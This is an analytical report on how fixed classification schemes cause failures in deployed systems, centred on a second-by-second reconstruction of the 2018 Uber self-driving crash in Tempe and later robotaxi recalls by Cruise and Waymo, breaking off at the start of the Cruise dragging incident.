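# When inputs fall between a system's categories: how classification schemes cause failures in deployed systems

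## What a category scheme is and how things fall across it

A category scheme is the fixed list of classes that a system can assign to its inputs, together with the rules for assigning them. Self-driving cars sort the objects around them into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and a few other classes. Online platforms sort posts into kinds of permitted and forbidden content, and emergency departments sort patients by complaint and urgency. People apply some of these schemes by hand and software applies others, but in every case what happens next depends on the class. It affects where the car predicts an object will go, whether the platform removes a post, and how long a patient waits.

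A category-crossing case is an input that belongs to two classes, lies between two, moves from one to another, or fits none. One example is the woman an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Whether such cases are a recurring cause of harm or only a memorable one depends on how we define "category-crossing" and "cause."

### How a class turns into an action

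Most current image classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples. For each input the network produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax usually turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the scores are $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the probability of class $i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

*Neural networks*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, uses a picture of a pear as an example. A network that scores each fruit as a separate yes-or-no question gives 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, which add up to 1.43. With softmax, the scores are 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06, which add up to 1. Unlike the first scores, the softmax scores indicate how likely each fruit is on the assumption that the picture shows exactly one of these four.

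A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it learned in training. Softmax converts its raw scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 therefore give the first class 79 percent, and so do raw scores of −8, −10 and −10. If the scores measure resemblance, the second input resembles none of the classes, yet the classifier reports the same confidence. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) states that the nearest class takes an input however anomalous it is, and that the confidence can be arbitrarily high. When two classes each get almost 50 percent, the input could be both things, halfway between them, or neither and equally far from both.

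Designers can add a residual class, often named "other" or "unknown", for whatever fits nowhere else. Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. Adding such a class to a network does not by itself open the closed set, because the network assigns a strange input to "unknown" only if that class outscores all the others.

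Later steps determine what happens after that. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware simpl prediction* documents a forecasting module in open-source driving software. The module converts incoming labels into its own, so truck, trailer and bus all become "large vehicle", bicycle becomes "cyclist", and unknown stays unknown. Whoever sets up the module also chooses which labels get a published forecast. In the documentation's example, those labels are vehicles and pedestrians, so the module publishes no forecast for an object labelled unknown, even though the car's sensors have detected it.

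Another driving package, listed in the ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, uses a different forecasting routine for each type of object. It predicts that vehicles will follow lanes left, right or straight on, and that pedestrians will keep a constant velocity, with some variation for their possible intentions. For cyclists, it uses a hybrid of the two methods. Forecasting an object's motion from its assigned class is called class-conditional prediction. With this method, the same person moving at the same speed can get a different predicted path just because the label is different.

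In content moderation, action can follow classification even more quickly. Wildlife Studios, a games company, reported more than 16 million moderation actions for 2024 in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Annual Transparency Report*. Some of them deleted toxic chat messages before other players could see them. The company attributes only about 1,100 removals and sanctions to players' reports, so automated tools presumably account for nearly all the rest. Triage is slower, and a nurse usually assigns the urgency level, but that level still determines the patient's place in the queue.

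### What an ideal scheme would need

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification in medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa, describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some further work. An ideal system, they write, has three properties. It applies consistent principles, as when someone files letters by the date they arrived. Its classes exclude one another, so each thing goes into only one box. It is also complete, so a botanist who comes across a new plant gives it a name and a place rather than ignoring it.

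Bowker and Star say that no working scheme they have looked at meets these requirements, and they doubt that any could. Libraries follow a catalogue system but shelve best sellers separately. Doctors disagree about which disease a patient has, especially when the disease is controversial or stigmatized. The International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities around the world use to record illness and death, has at least four overlapping sorting principles and leaves out diseases that are too rare to matter statistically. These case studies don't prove that a perfect scheme is impossible, but they include schemes that still had gaps after experts had revised them for a century.

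Road schemes have the same weakness because they mix principles of classification. They classify a truck by what it is but a cyclist by what the person is doing, so a person can leave the "cyclist" category by getting off the bike.

Schemes that look ideal tend to look that way because someone chose the inputs. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives the example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of test images with ten classes, including airplane, cat, ship and truck. Every image belongs to one of the ten, because the list is fixed and known in advance. A classifier trained and tested on CIFAR-10 is given only images from those classes. Once deployed, it also receives images that belong to none of them, and *Open Horizons* describes the resulting behaviour as unpredictable.

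### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Classes are still useful, and not every input is hard to classify. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is much less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart explained that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Nobody can deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule, so someone has to decide it and take responsibility for what follows. A closed-set classifier also decides penumbral cases, but it returns the same kind of answer as it does for a car, so nothing shows that someone should have made the decision.

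Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, thought that even the core was less settled than this. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller held that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing what the rule is for.

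Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues (2023), in *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, tested something close to this. They showed 200 people rules such as a ban on electronic devices in a theatre, sometimes with a stated purpose, and asked which pictured objects would break the rule. People were most likely to pick a flashlight, a doubtful electronic device, when the managers' stated worry was distracting light. The purpose generally affected judgments about doubtful objects more than judgments about clear ones. It still affected some clear ones: people picked a boombox most often when the worry was noise or when they read no purpose. Judgments about a tablet computer hardly changed, and for roughly 72 percent of the objects the purpose made little difference. These results support both Fuller's view that purpose can affect even clear cases and Hart's view that most clear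 cases stay settled.

People also tend to underestimate the penumbra. David Turner turned Hart's rule into an online game, as a parallel to content moderation, in which players judge a series of cases. Dan Luu's analysis of the results, *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, reports that 36,902 players produced 9,432 different sets of answers, and that only 11.7 percent of players gave the most popular set. The two next most popular sets differed only over a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial, a case very similar to Fuller's truck. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is on any single case. If players agreed 90 percent of the time on each of twenty independent questions, only 12 percent would give the majority answer to all twenty. But a moderator also judges many cases, so small disagreements add up in the same way.

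Hart also used the example to criticize the American legal realists, Schauer explains. Hart thought they had spent so long on difficult appeals that they took the law to be far more uncertain than it is. Readers of accident reports can make the same mistake, because investigators write at length about the strange cases, while nobody writes a report on the enormous number of inputs that a system classified correctly and acted on without incident. A collection of accidents involving inputs that cross categories can show that such inputs cause harm, but not what share of all failures they account for.

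### Five kinds of category-crossing case

Inputs can cross a scheme in at least five ways. The sorting that follows is this report's own and not an established taxonomy.

A composite case belongs to two classes at once. An example is a picture of a bowl of apples and oranges, when each picture must get one fruit label. For such cases, Google tells its students to run a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class instead of using softmax. This works because the scheme already includes the right classes, and the only problem is that it allows a single answer.

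An intermediate case lies between two classes and is a poor example of both. The linguist William Labov showed people vessels with handles, of the same height but different widths, and asked what to call them. As Waldon and colleagues recount, people said "bowl" only for the fairly wide ones. Some vessel between the narrowest and the widest fits neither "cup" nor "bowl" well, and giving it both labels would describe it badly.

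A changing case moves from one class to another while the system is tracking it. For example, a cyclist reaches a crossing, gets off and walks, becoming a pedestrian. Each moment may be easy to label, but the change is difficult to handle because a forecast made for a cyclist no longer holds, and the system has to determine how much of its earlier information about the rider to keep.

In a context-dependent case, the class depends on facts missing from the system's input. An X-ray of a bag can show a kitchen knife, but not whether the owner is a cook taking it to work or someone taking it to a fight as a weapon. Labov found a milder version of this when he asked people to imagine the vessels full of mashed potatoes. They applied the word "bowl" to narrower vessels than before, although the shapes had not changed, so a sharper image of a vessel would not have helped anyone predict the answer.

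The last kind of case falls outside every class. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a contest in which the training images covered 1,000 plant species. The organisers warned entrants that a large fraction of the test images showed none of those species and that some might not show plants at all. All 1,000 answers are wrong for such images, so the entrants' systems had to learn to reject them, a task researchers call open-set recognition.

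If the scheme has a residual class, cases that fit none of its other classes may end up there alongside unrelated cases. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, cites the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 codes for jobs "not elsewhere classified". Statisticians gave a job one of these codes when too few people held it. Star points out that this rule would make a prime minister a residual, since it considers how rare a job is and not how important. She also writes that in the early years of AIDS, patients who were not gay men, such as people who had received blood transfusions, did not fit the working picture of the disease and remained unclassified for several years.

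These kinds of case overlap. A cyclist who gets off and walks is a changing case, and then a composite one while wheeling the bicycle along. Whether something counts as either kind also depends on the scheme. If the scheme had a class for "person with bicycle", the same walker would fit in one category, but would fall across categories again if a child climbed onto the saddle.

### When category-crossing counts as a cause

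An odd object at the scene of an accident may have had nothing to do with it. To call category-crossing a cause of some harm, four things should hold:

1. The input crossed the scheme that the system was using at the time.
2. The system sensed the input.
3. The system's response depended on the class.
4. A response that ignored the class would have avoided the harm or reduced it.

A hypothetical warehouse robot stops for people and nudges parcels out of its way. A child has climbed into a cardboard box. The robot's camera detects the box, the classifier labels it "parcel", and the robot pushes it down a step. All four conditions hold, since a robot that stopped for anything in its path would have done no harm. If the camera had been broken and registered nothing, the child in the box would have been just as hard to classify, but the accident would have been a failure of sensing. If the robot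 had tried to stop and its brakes had failed, the label would have made no difference.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. An investigator can often use sensor logs and timings to work out whether braking for any obstacle would have been enough. In moderation, it is less clear what a response that ignores the class would be. It might mean holding a post back until a person has read it, but whether this would have reduced the harm is partly a matter of judgement, since delay also does harm. In triage, such a response might mean acting on a dangerously low blood pressure whatever complaint the nurse wrote down.

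The first condition also rules out the ordinary misclassification of a clear case. Suppose a classifier takes an adult standing in daylight on an empty road for a lamp post. The mistake is serious, and the third and fourth conditions may well hold, but the scheme had the right class and the person clearly belonged in it. More training data or a better network could fix the error without changing the list of classes. If such errors counted, category-crossing would include nearly every harmful mistake a classifier makes, and the claim that it is a recurring cause would be true but uninformative.

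The line between clear and doubtful cases is itself unclear. A workable check is to ask whether people who know the scheme's written rules and can see the whole object would independently give it the same class. If they would, and the system did not assign that class, the fault is in the classifier. It is better to ask several people separately, because many of the players in Turner's game who found the answers obvious were in a minority.

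## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking east across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. A Volvo XC90 was coming north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), driven by software that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. One Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

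The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical detail, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the full analysis. The car had recorded how its software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go, so it is easy to follow how each label affected the car's behaviour.

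### From a sensor reading to a predicted path

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software processed their data in five steps:

1. **Detect.** Register that there is an object.
2. **Track.** Record the object's successive positions and calculate its speed and heading.
3. **Classify.** Label it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
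4. **Assign a goal.** Choose what an object of that class, in that place, is probably trying to do. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along the lane.
5. **Predict a path.** Combine the goal with the tracking history to generate possible trajectories.

If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan or began to avoid a collision.

The software tracked each object before classifying it, so it could calculate the object's speed and direction without a class. It needed the class only for the last two steps, which are an example of class-conditional prediction. "Other" was the scheme's residual class.

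### The timeline

The NTSB lists the moments when the class or the predicted path changed, and each entry holds until the next one. The car was in the right-hand of two northbound through lanes, and Herzberg was approaching from the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
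| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Software treats her as a new object with no history and no known velocity |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | Class has changed, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Class has held, so some history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | History lost at each change |
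| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | Class has changed, so no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Class has held |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Steering around her is no longer possible; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
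| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the software off |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no class for a pedestrian with a bicycle. Some other accounts are less clear about this. In *What's my role?*, an analysis of responsibility for the crash, Ryan et al. (2024) write that the software did not "consistently" recognise her as someone on foot with a bicycle, which wrongly suggests that it sometimes did. The reported order of the labels also changed during the investigation. Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings and gave the order as unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle. The final timeline starts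 with "vehicle" and has many more changes.

The car's speed fell because it was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. Its plan to steer around her, made 1.5 seconds before impact, would have made sense only if she had been standing still. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so the software had chosen to pass on the side she was walking towards.

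### Three rules that hid a person crossing the road

Under the first rule, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The lidar had been detecting Herzberg for a full second when, 4.2 seconds before impact, her label changed from "other" to "vehicle" and the software predicted that she would stay where she was. The software had already dropped the radar's estimate of her speed when the lidar detected her as a new object. The timeline gives exact times for five changes of class, and there were several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Each change restarted her track, although she was doing the same thing throughout.

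Lost history does not fully explain the failure. The software classified the object as a bicycle from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up about a second of new history showing it moving sideways across the road. The software still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The standard goal it assigned to a bicycle in a lane was to follow that lane, and this goal seems to have outweighed the observed motion. This is an inference, because the NTSB notes that path prediction depended on more factors than its timeline shows. If it is right, keeping the history would not have been enough without also changing the goals.

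Under the second rule, the software assigned no goal to objects in the residual class, "other", because it could not predict where they were going. It treated them as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. This rule applied to Herzberg from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, on and off for the next second and a half, and again from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds.

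The third rule was that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB counts this among the reasons the system failed to predict Herzberg's path, although the rule never strictly applied to her because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. If "pedestrian" had been one of the labels she was switching between, a brief classification as one would have given her neither a goal nor a history. The NTSB automation report indicates that the software had no goal of crossing midblock for cyclists either, so the same gap affected her when she was classified as a "bicycle".

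Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The brick paving on the median beside the crash site also looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing. Uber's training covered jaywalkers, along with cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, but its software did not account for jaywalkers.

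### Action suppression and the braking limits

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had finally placed her in the car's path. Its response then depended on two limits: a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and a maximum jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. At that jerk, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. When the software detected one, it held back its braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

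If the danger remained after the second was up, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

These rules worked badly together. The system defined an emergency as a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. A second later, the car would be closer to the obstacle and would need to brake harder, unless the obstacle had moved or the software had misjudged it. A real hazard that stayed in the way would therefore almost always lead to the alarm and the gradual slowdown. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a small communication delay, it is unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

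### Whether the car could have stopped

The recorded speeds make it possible to work out when it was too late to stop. The calculation is this report's own and not the NTSB's. A car travelling at speed $v_0$, with jerk limit $j$ and deceleration limit $a$, reaches full permitted braking after $t = a/j$ seconds and stops within

$$d = v_0 t - \frac{j t^3}{6} + \frac{(v_0 - j t^2/2)^2}{2a}.$$

At 45 mph, $v_0$ is 20.1 m/s, and with Uber's limits $t$ is 1.4 seconds. The car travels about 26 m while the braking builds up and another 16 or 17 m at the maximum permitted braking, about 42 m in total.

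The recorded speeds put the car roughly 48 m from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds before the crash and 22 m from it at 1.2 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. If the car had begun braking then, it could have stopped about 6 m short of Herzberg without exceeding either limit. That stop would not have counted as an emergency, so it would not have triggered action suppression. The last chance to stop this way came about 2.2 seconds before impact. When the software recognised the danger at 1.2 seconds, the car had about half the distance it needed for such a stop.

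The same arithmetic suggests that the software's earlier delay was a bigger problem than action suppression. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, still within its limits, it would have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low to mid 30s instead of at 39 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept it from reaching full braking in time. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. The police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had reached that rate instantly at 1.2 seconds, which no real brakes can quite do, it would have stopped after about 21 m, just short of her. The harder braking might well have saved her life, but the software had already let more than three seconds go by in which gentler braking would have been enough.

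### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It started again on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph. By then it had changed much of the design, as the NTSB describes:

| | At the time of the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | Earlier positions discarded | All earlier positions kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
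| Emergency detected | One-second suppression | No suppression |
| Collision unavoidable | Alarm and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| People in the car | One operator | Two, with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road |

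The NTSB does not list a separate change to the rule for "other" objects. But if the software now keeps their earlier positions, it could presumably use those positions to calculate their direction of travel.

At the NTSB's request, Uber also simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. The new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact and avoided the collision.

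The simulation is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash with the same sensor data, but it doesn't show which changes mattered. The new version got the class right, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if the label switched repeatedly but the system kept the tracking history. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a single crash it already knew about. The company reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car has to judge hazards from farther away, and unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous.

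### The emergency brakes that were switched off

The Volvo had a factory-installed system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no means of prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

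Volvo simulated how its system would have performed, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. Even with no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. A car that braked too late to stop within the distances given above might therefore still have missed her.

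The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, a generous assumption for a dark road. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the top speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was going slightly faster than that 1.4 seconds before impact. But a physical test supports the simulation's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

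So an ordinary production car would probably have done better that night than Uber's test vehicle. Volvo's system also relied on classes, since it was designed to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. But by removing it, Uber had removed a second system that could have caught the first one's mistake.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account streamed a television show for the whole drive. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed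 that she had not touched it in that time.

The evidence that the operator could have prevented the crash is strong. Street lights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the operator's view. When police recreated the scene, the officer driving could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend. That limit looks cautious, if anything, because by the arithmetic above the car was still about 40 m away at that point and needed only a little over 20 m to stop under full braking.

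In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was originally charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). By then Uber no longer had a self-driving business. It had announced in 2020 that it was selling the unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

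*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, objects to this way of assigning responsibility. It applies Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a larger system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The idea fits much of the evidence. Uber relied on the operator to deal with the emergencies its software could not handle, but the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. The better the system performs, the less closely they watch it. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

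The idea can also excuse too much. Streaming a television show goes beyond becoming less attentive over 73 uneventful trips. Uber banned operators from using their phones while driving, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe reminded them of the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking it and dismissed nine of them. But those dismissals show that Uber knew about the problem. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. About five months before the crash, the company had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

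The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. According to the NTSB operations report, Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety at the time of the crash, but no operational safety division or formal safety plan. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, 2019). The board also cited the state's limited oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it thought might have been due to the methamphetamine in her blood.

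The board did not include classification in its statement of probable cause, but in one of its 19 findings it faulted Uber for not managing the known limitations of its software, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so its safety depends on the safeguards around it. That approach is sensible for preventing future crashes, whatever software error comes next, but we can infer little from the probable cause about how much the category scheme contributed. An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking system, or software that had kept track of where Herzberg was going would each probably have prevented the crash. All three had to fail for the crash to happen, so the failure of one does not rule out the others as causes.

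### Category-crossing as a cause

Of the four conditions for calling category-crossing a cause, three hold up well here.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and recorded no sensor failures during the trip. Its response depended unusually heavily on how it classified her, and its predictions of her path had little to do with how she was moving. The software predicted that she would stand still when her label changed, and that she would follow the lane when the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle".

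The software could have ignored how it classified her and assumed that she would keep walking as before. The NTSB puts her about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and just inside the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Given the lane widths, she covered about 10 feet in those 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk. At that pace she would have reached the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first recorded her as partly in it. A straight line through her first few positions would thus have predicted the conflict more than two seconds in advance, while the car still had over 70 m to stop. These positions are approximate, and a car that braked for every straight line leading into its lane would also brake for people who were about to stop at the kerb. Still, in this case a response that ignored her class would very probably have prevented the collision.

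The remaining condition, that the input fell between the scheme's categories, is doubtful. The input did combine a person and a bicycle. Herzberg was walking east with the bicycle on her left, so a car coming from the south faced a person from the side, with parts of a bicycle sticking out in front of and behind her. The NTSB calls her a pedestrian throughout, while *Unsafe at any AUC* calls her a bicyclist. But most people who saw the whole scene and knew that the choices were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other would probably choose "pedestrian". If so, Uber's classifier got a fairly clear case wrong even though the right class was available.

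The order of the labels only partly supports that reading. If the software had trouble because she resembled both a pedestrian and a cyclist, it should have switched between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". For the first three seconds it switched between "vehicle" and "other", neither of which described the woman or her bicycle. It first chose "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 m away. The early labels look more like ordinary errors at a distance, and only the later ones look like trouble with classifying a person and a bicycle together. The timeline records only the label chosen each time, not the scores behind it, so we can't tell whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second. The NTSB doesn't identify what made the classifier fail either. In one passage of its final report, it attributes the failure to the missing crosswalk, but that explains why the software assigned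 her no goal, not why it labelled her a vehicle. In another, it says only that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

The rules the system applied after classifying an object are much better documented. They would have caused the same trouble for any object whose label kept changing, whether because it belonged to two classes or because the classifier was unsure.

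## Bent buses, towed trucks and other robotaxi collisions since 2023

In Tempe, Uber's software mislabelled a pedestrian and also attached bad predictions to the labels, so it is hard to tell how much harm the predictions would have done alone. Two minor robotaxi collisions in 2023 help separate the two problems. In both, the software seems to have roughly identified what was ahead but mispredicted how it would move.

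Most of the evidence comes from recall reports, which companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Robotaxi companies usually own their cars, so a recall tends to mean a software update, which the company has often finished before it files the report. The reports are short and the companies write them themselves, but most describe the conditions under which the fault occurs.

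### A bus with a hidden front

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed, which Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* calls reasonable and predictable behaviour.

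The software had identified the bus as one that could bend. The rear of such a bus normally follows the front, so a forecast for the front section also serves for the rear. But as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of its front. The software kept forecasting that the front section was moving ahead, and treated the rear as moving with it. As a result, the car braked too late, even though the rear section was slowing down in full view.

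Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives three conditions for the fault:

- The software at first perceived both sections of the vehicle.
- The vehicle then moved so that its rear section completely hid its front section.
- It slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front disappearing.

The software's prediction was worse because it had detected the front section of the bus. A car that arrived a little later and detected only the back would presumably have braked in time.

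Cruise recalled 300 driving systems and updated them within two days. It described the problem as exceptionally rare and said its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. The mileage is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a software release on January 12, 2023 introduced the fault, and Cruise does not say how many of the miles came after that date.

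The bus collision meets three of the four conditions for calling category-crossing a cause. The car sensed the bus, its prediction depended on the bus's class, and braking in response to the rear section's measured speed would probably have prevented the collision. But the bus did not fall between the software's categories, because the software could represent articulated vehicles and correctly treated the bus as one. Prediction based on an object's class can therefore fail even when the class is not in doubt.

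### One pickup, two robotaxis

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

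According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the fault could occur when the wheels on a towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned significantly, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following behind it. A pickup towed backwards has its steered front wheels at the rear, and if they are turned, they can hold it off to one side. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles.

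Waymo says its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly, but does not say what the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would, or that it would go where its wheels pointed, as it would under its own power. Either prediction could have indicated that the lane would soon be clear.

The towed pickup is a better example of a category-crossing case than the bus. It was built as a truck and was being towed like a trailer, but it moved like neither. Waymo does not list its classes in the report, so its scheme may have included such a vehicle, but the narrow conditions it gives suggest that its usual predictions for towed vehicles did not cover this one. The pickup's tracking history would have been a better guide, because it showed the pickup moving steadily forward while taking up part of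 the lane. A car that expected this to continue would have kept its distance.

The second collision also makes a temporary sensor glitch an unlikely explanation, because two cars with the same software met the same odd object and appear to have made the same mistake. Every car in a robotaxi fleet can share the same flaw, whereas one human driver misjudging a strange load does not make the next driver any more likely to misjudge it.

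### A run-over classed as a side impact

Cruise's most serious crash involved the classification of an event. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

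*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present Cruise in the best possible light. The public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted.

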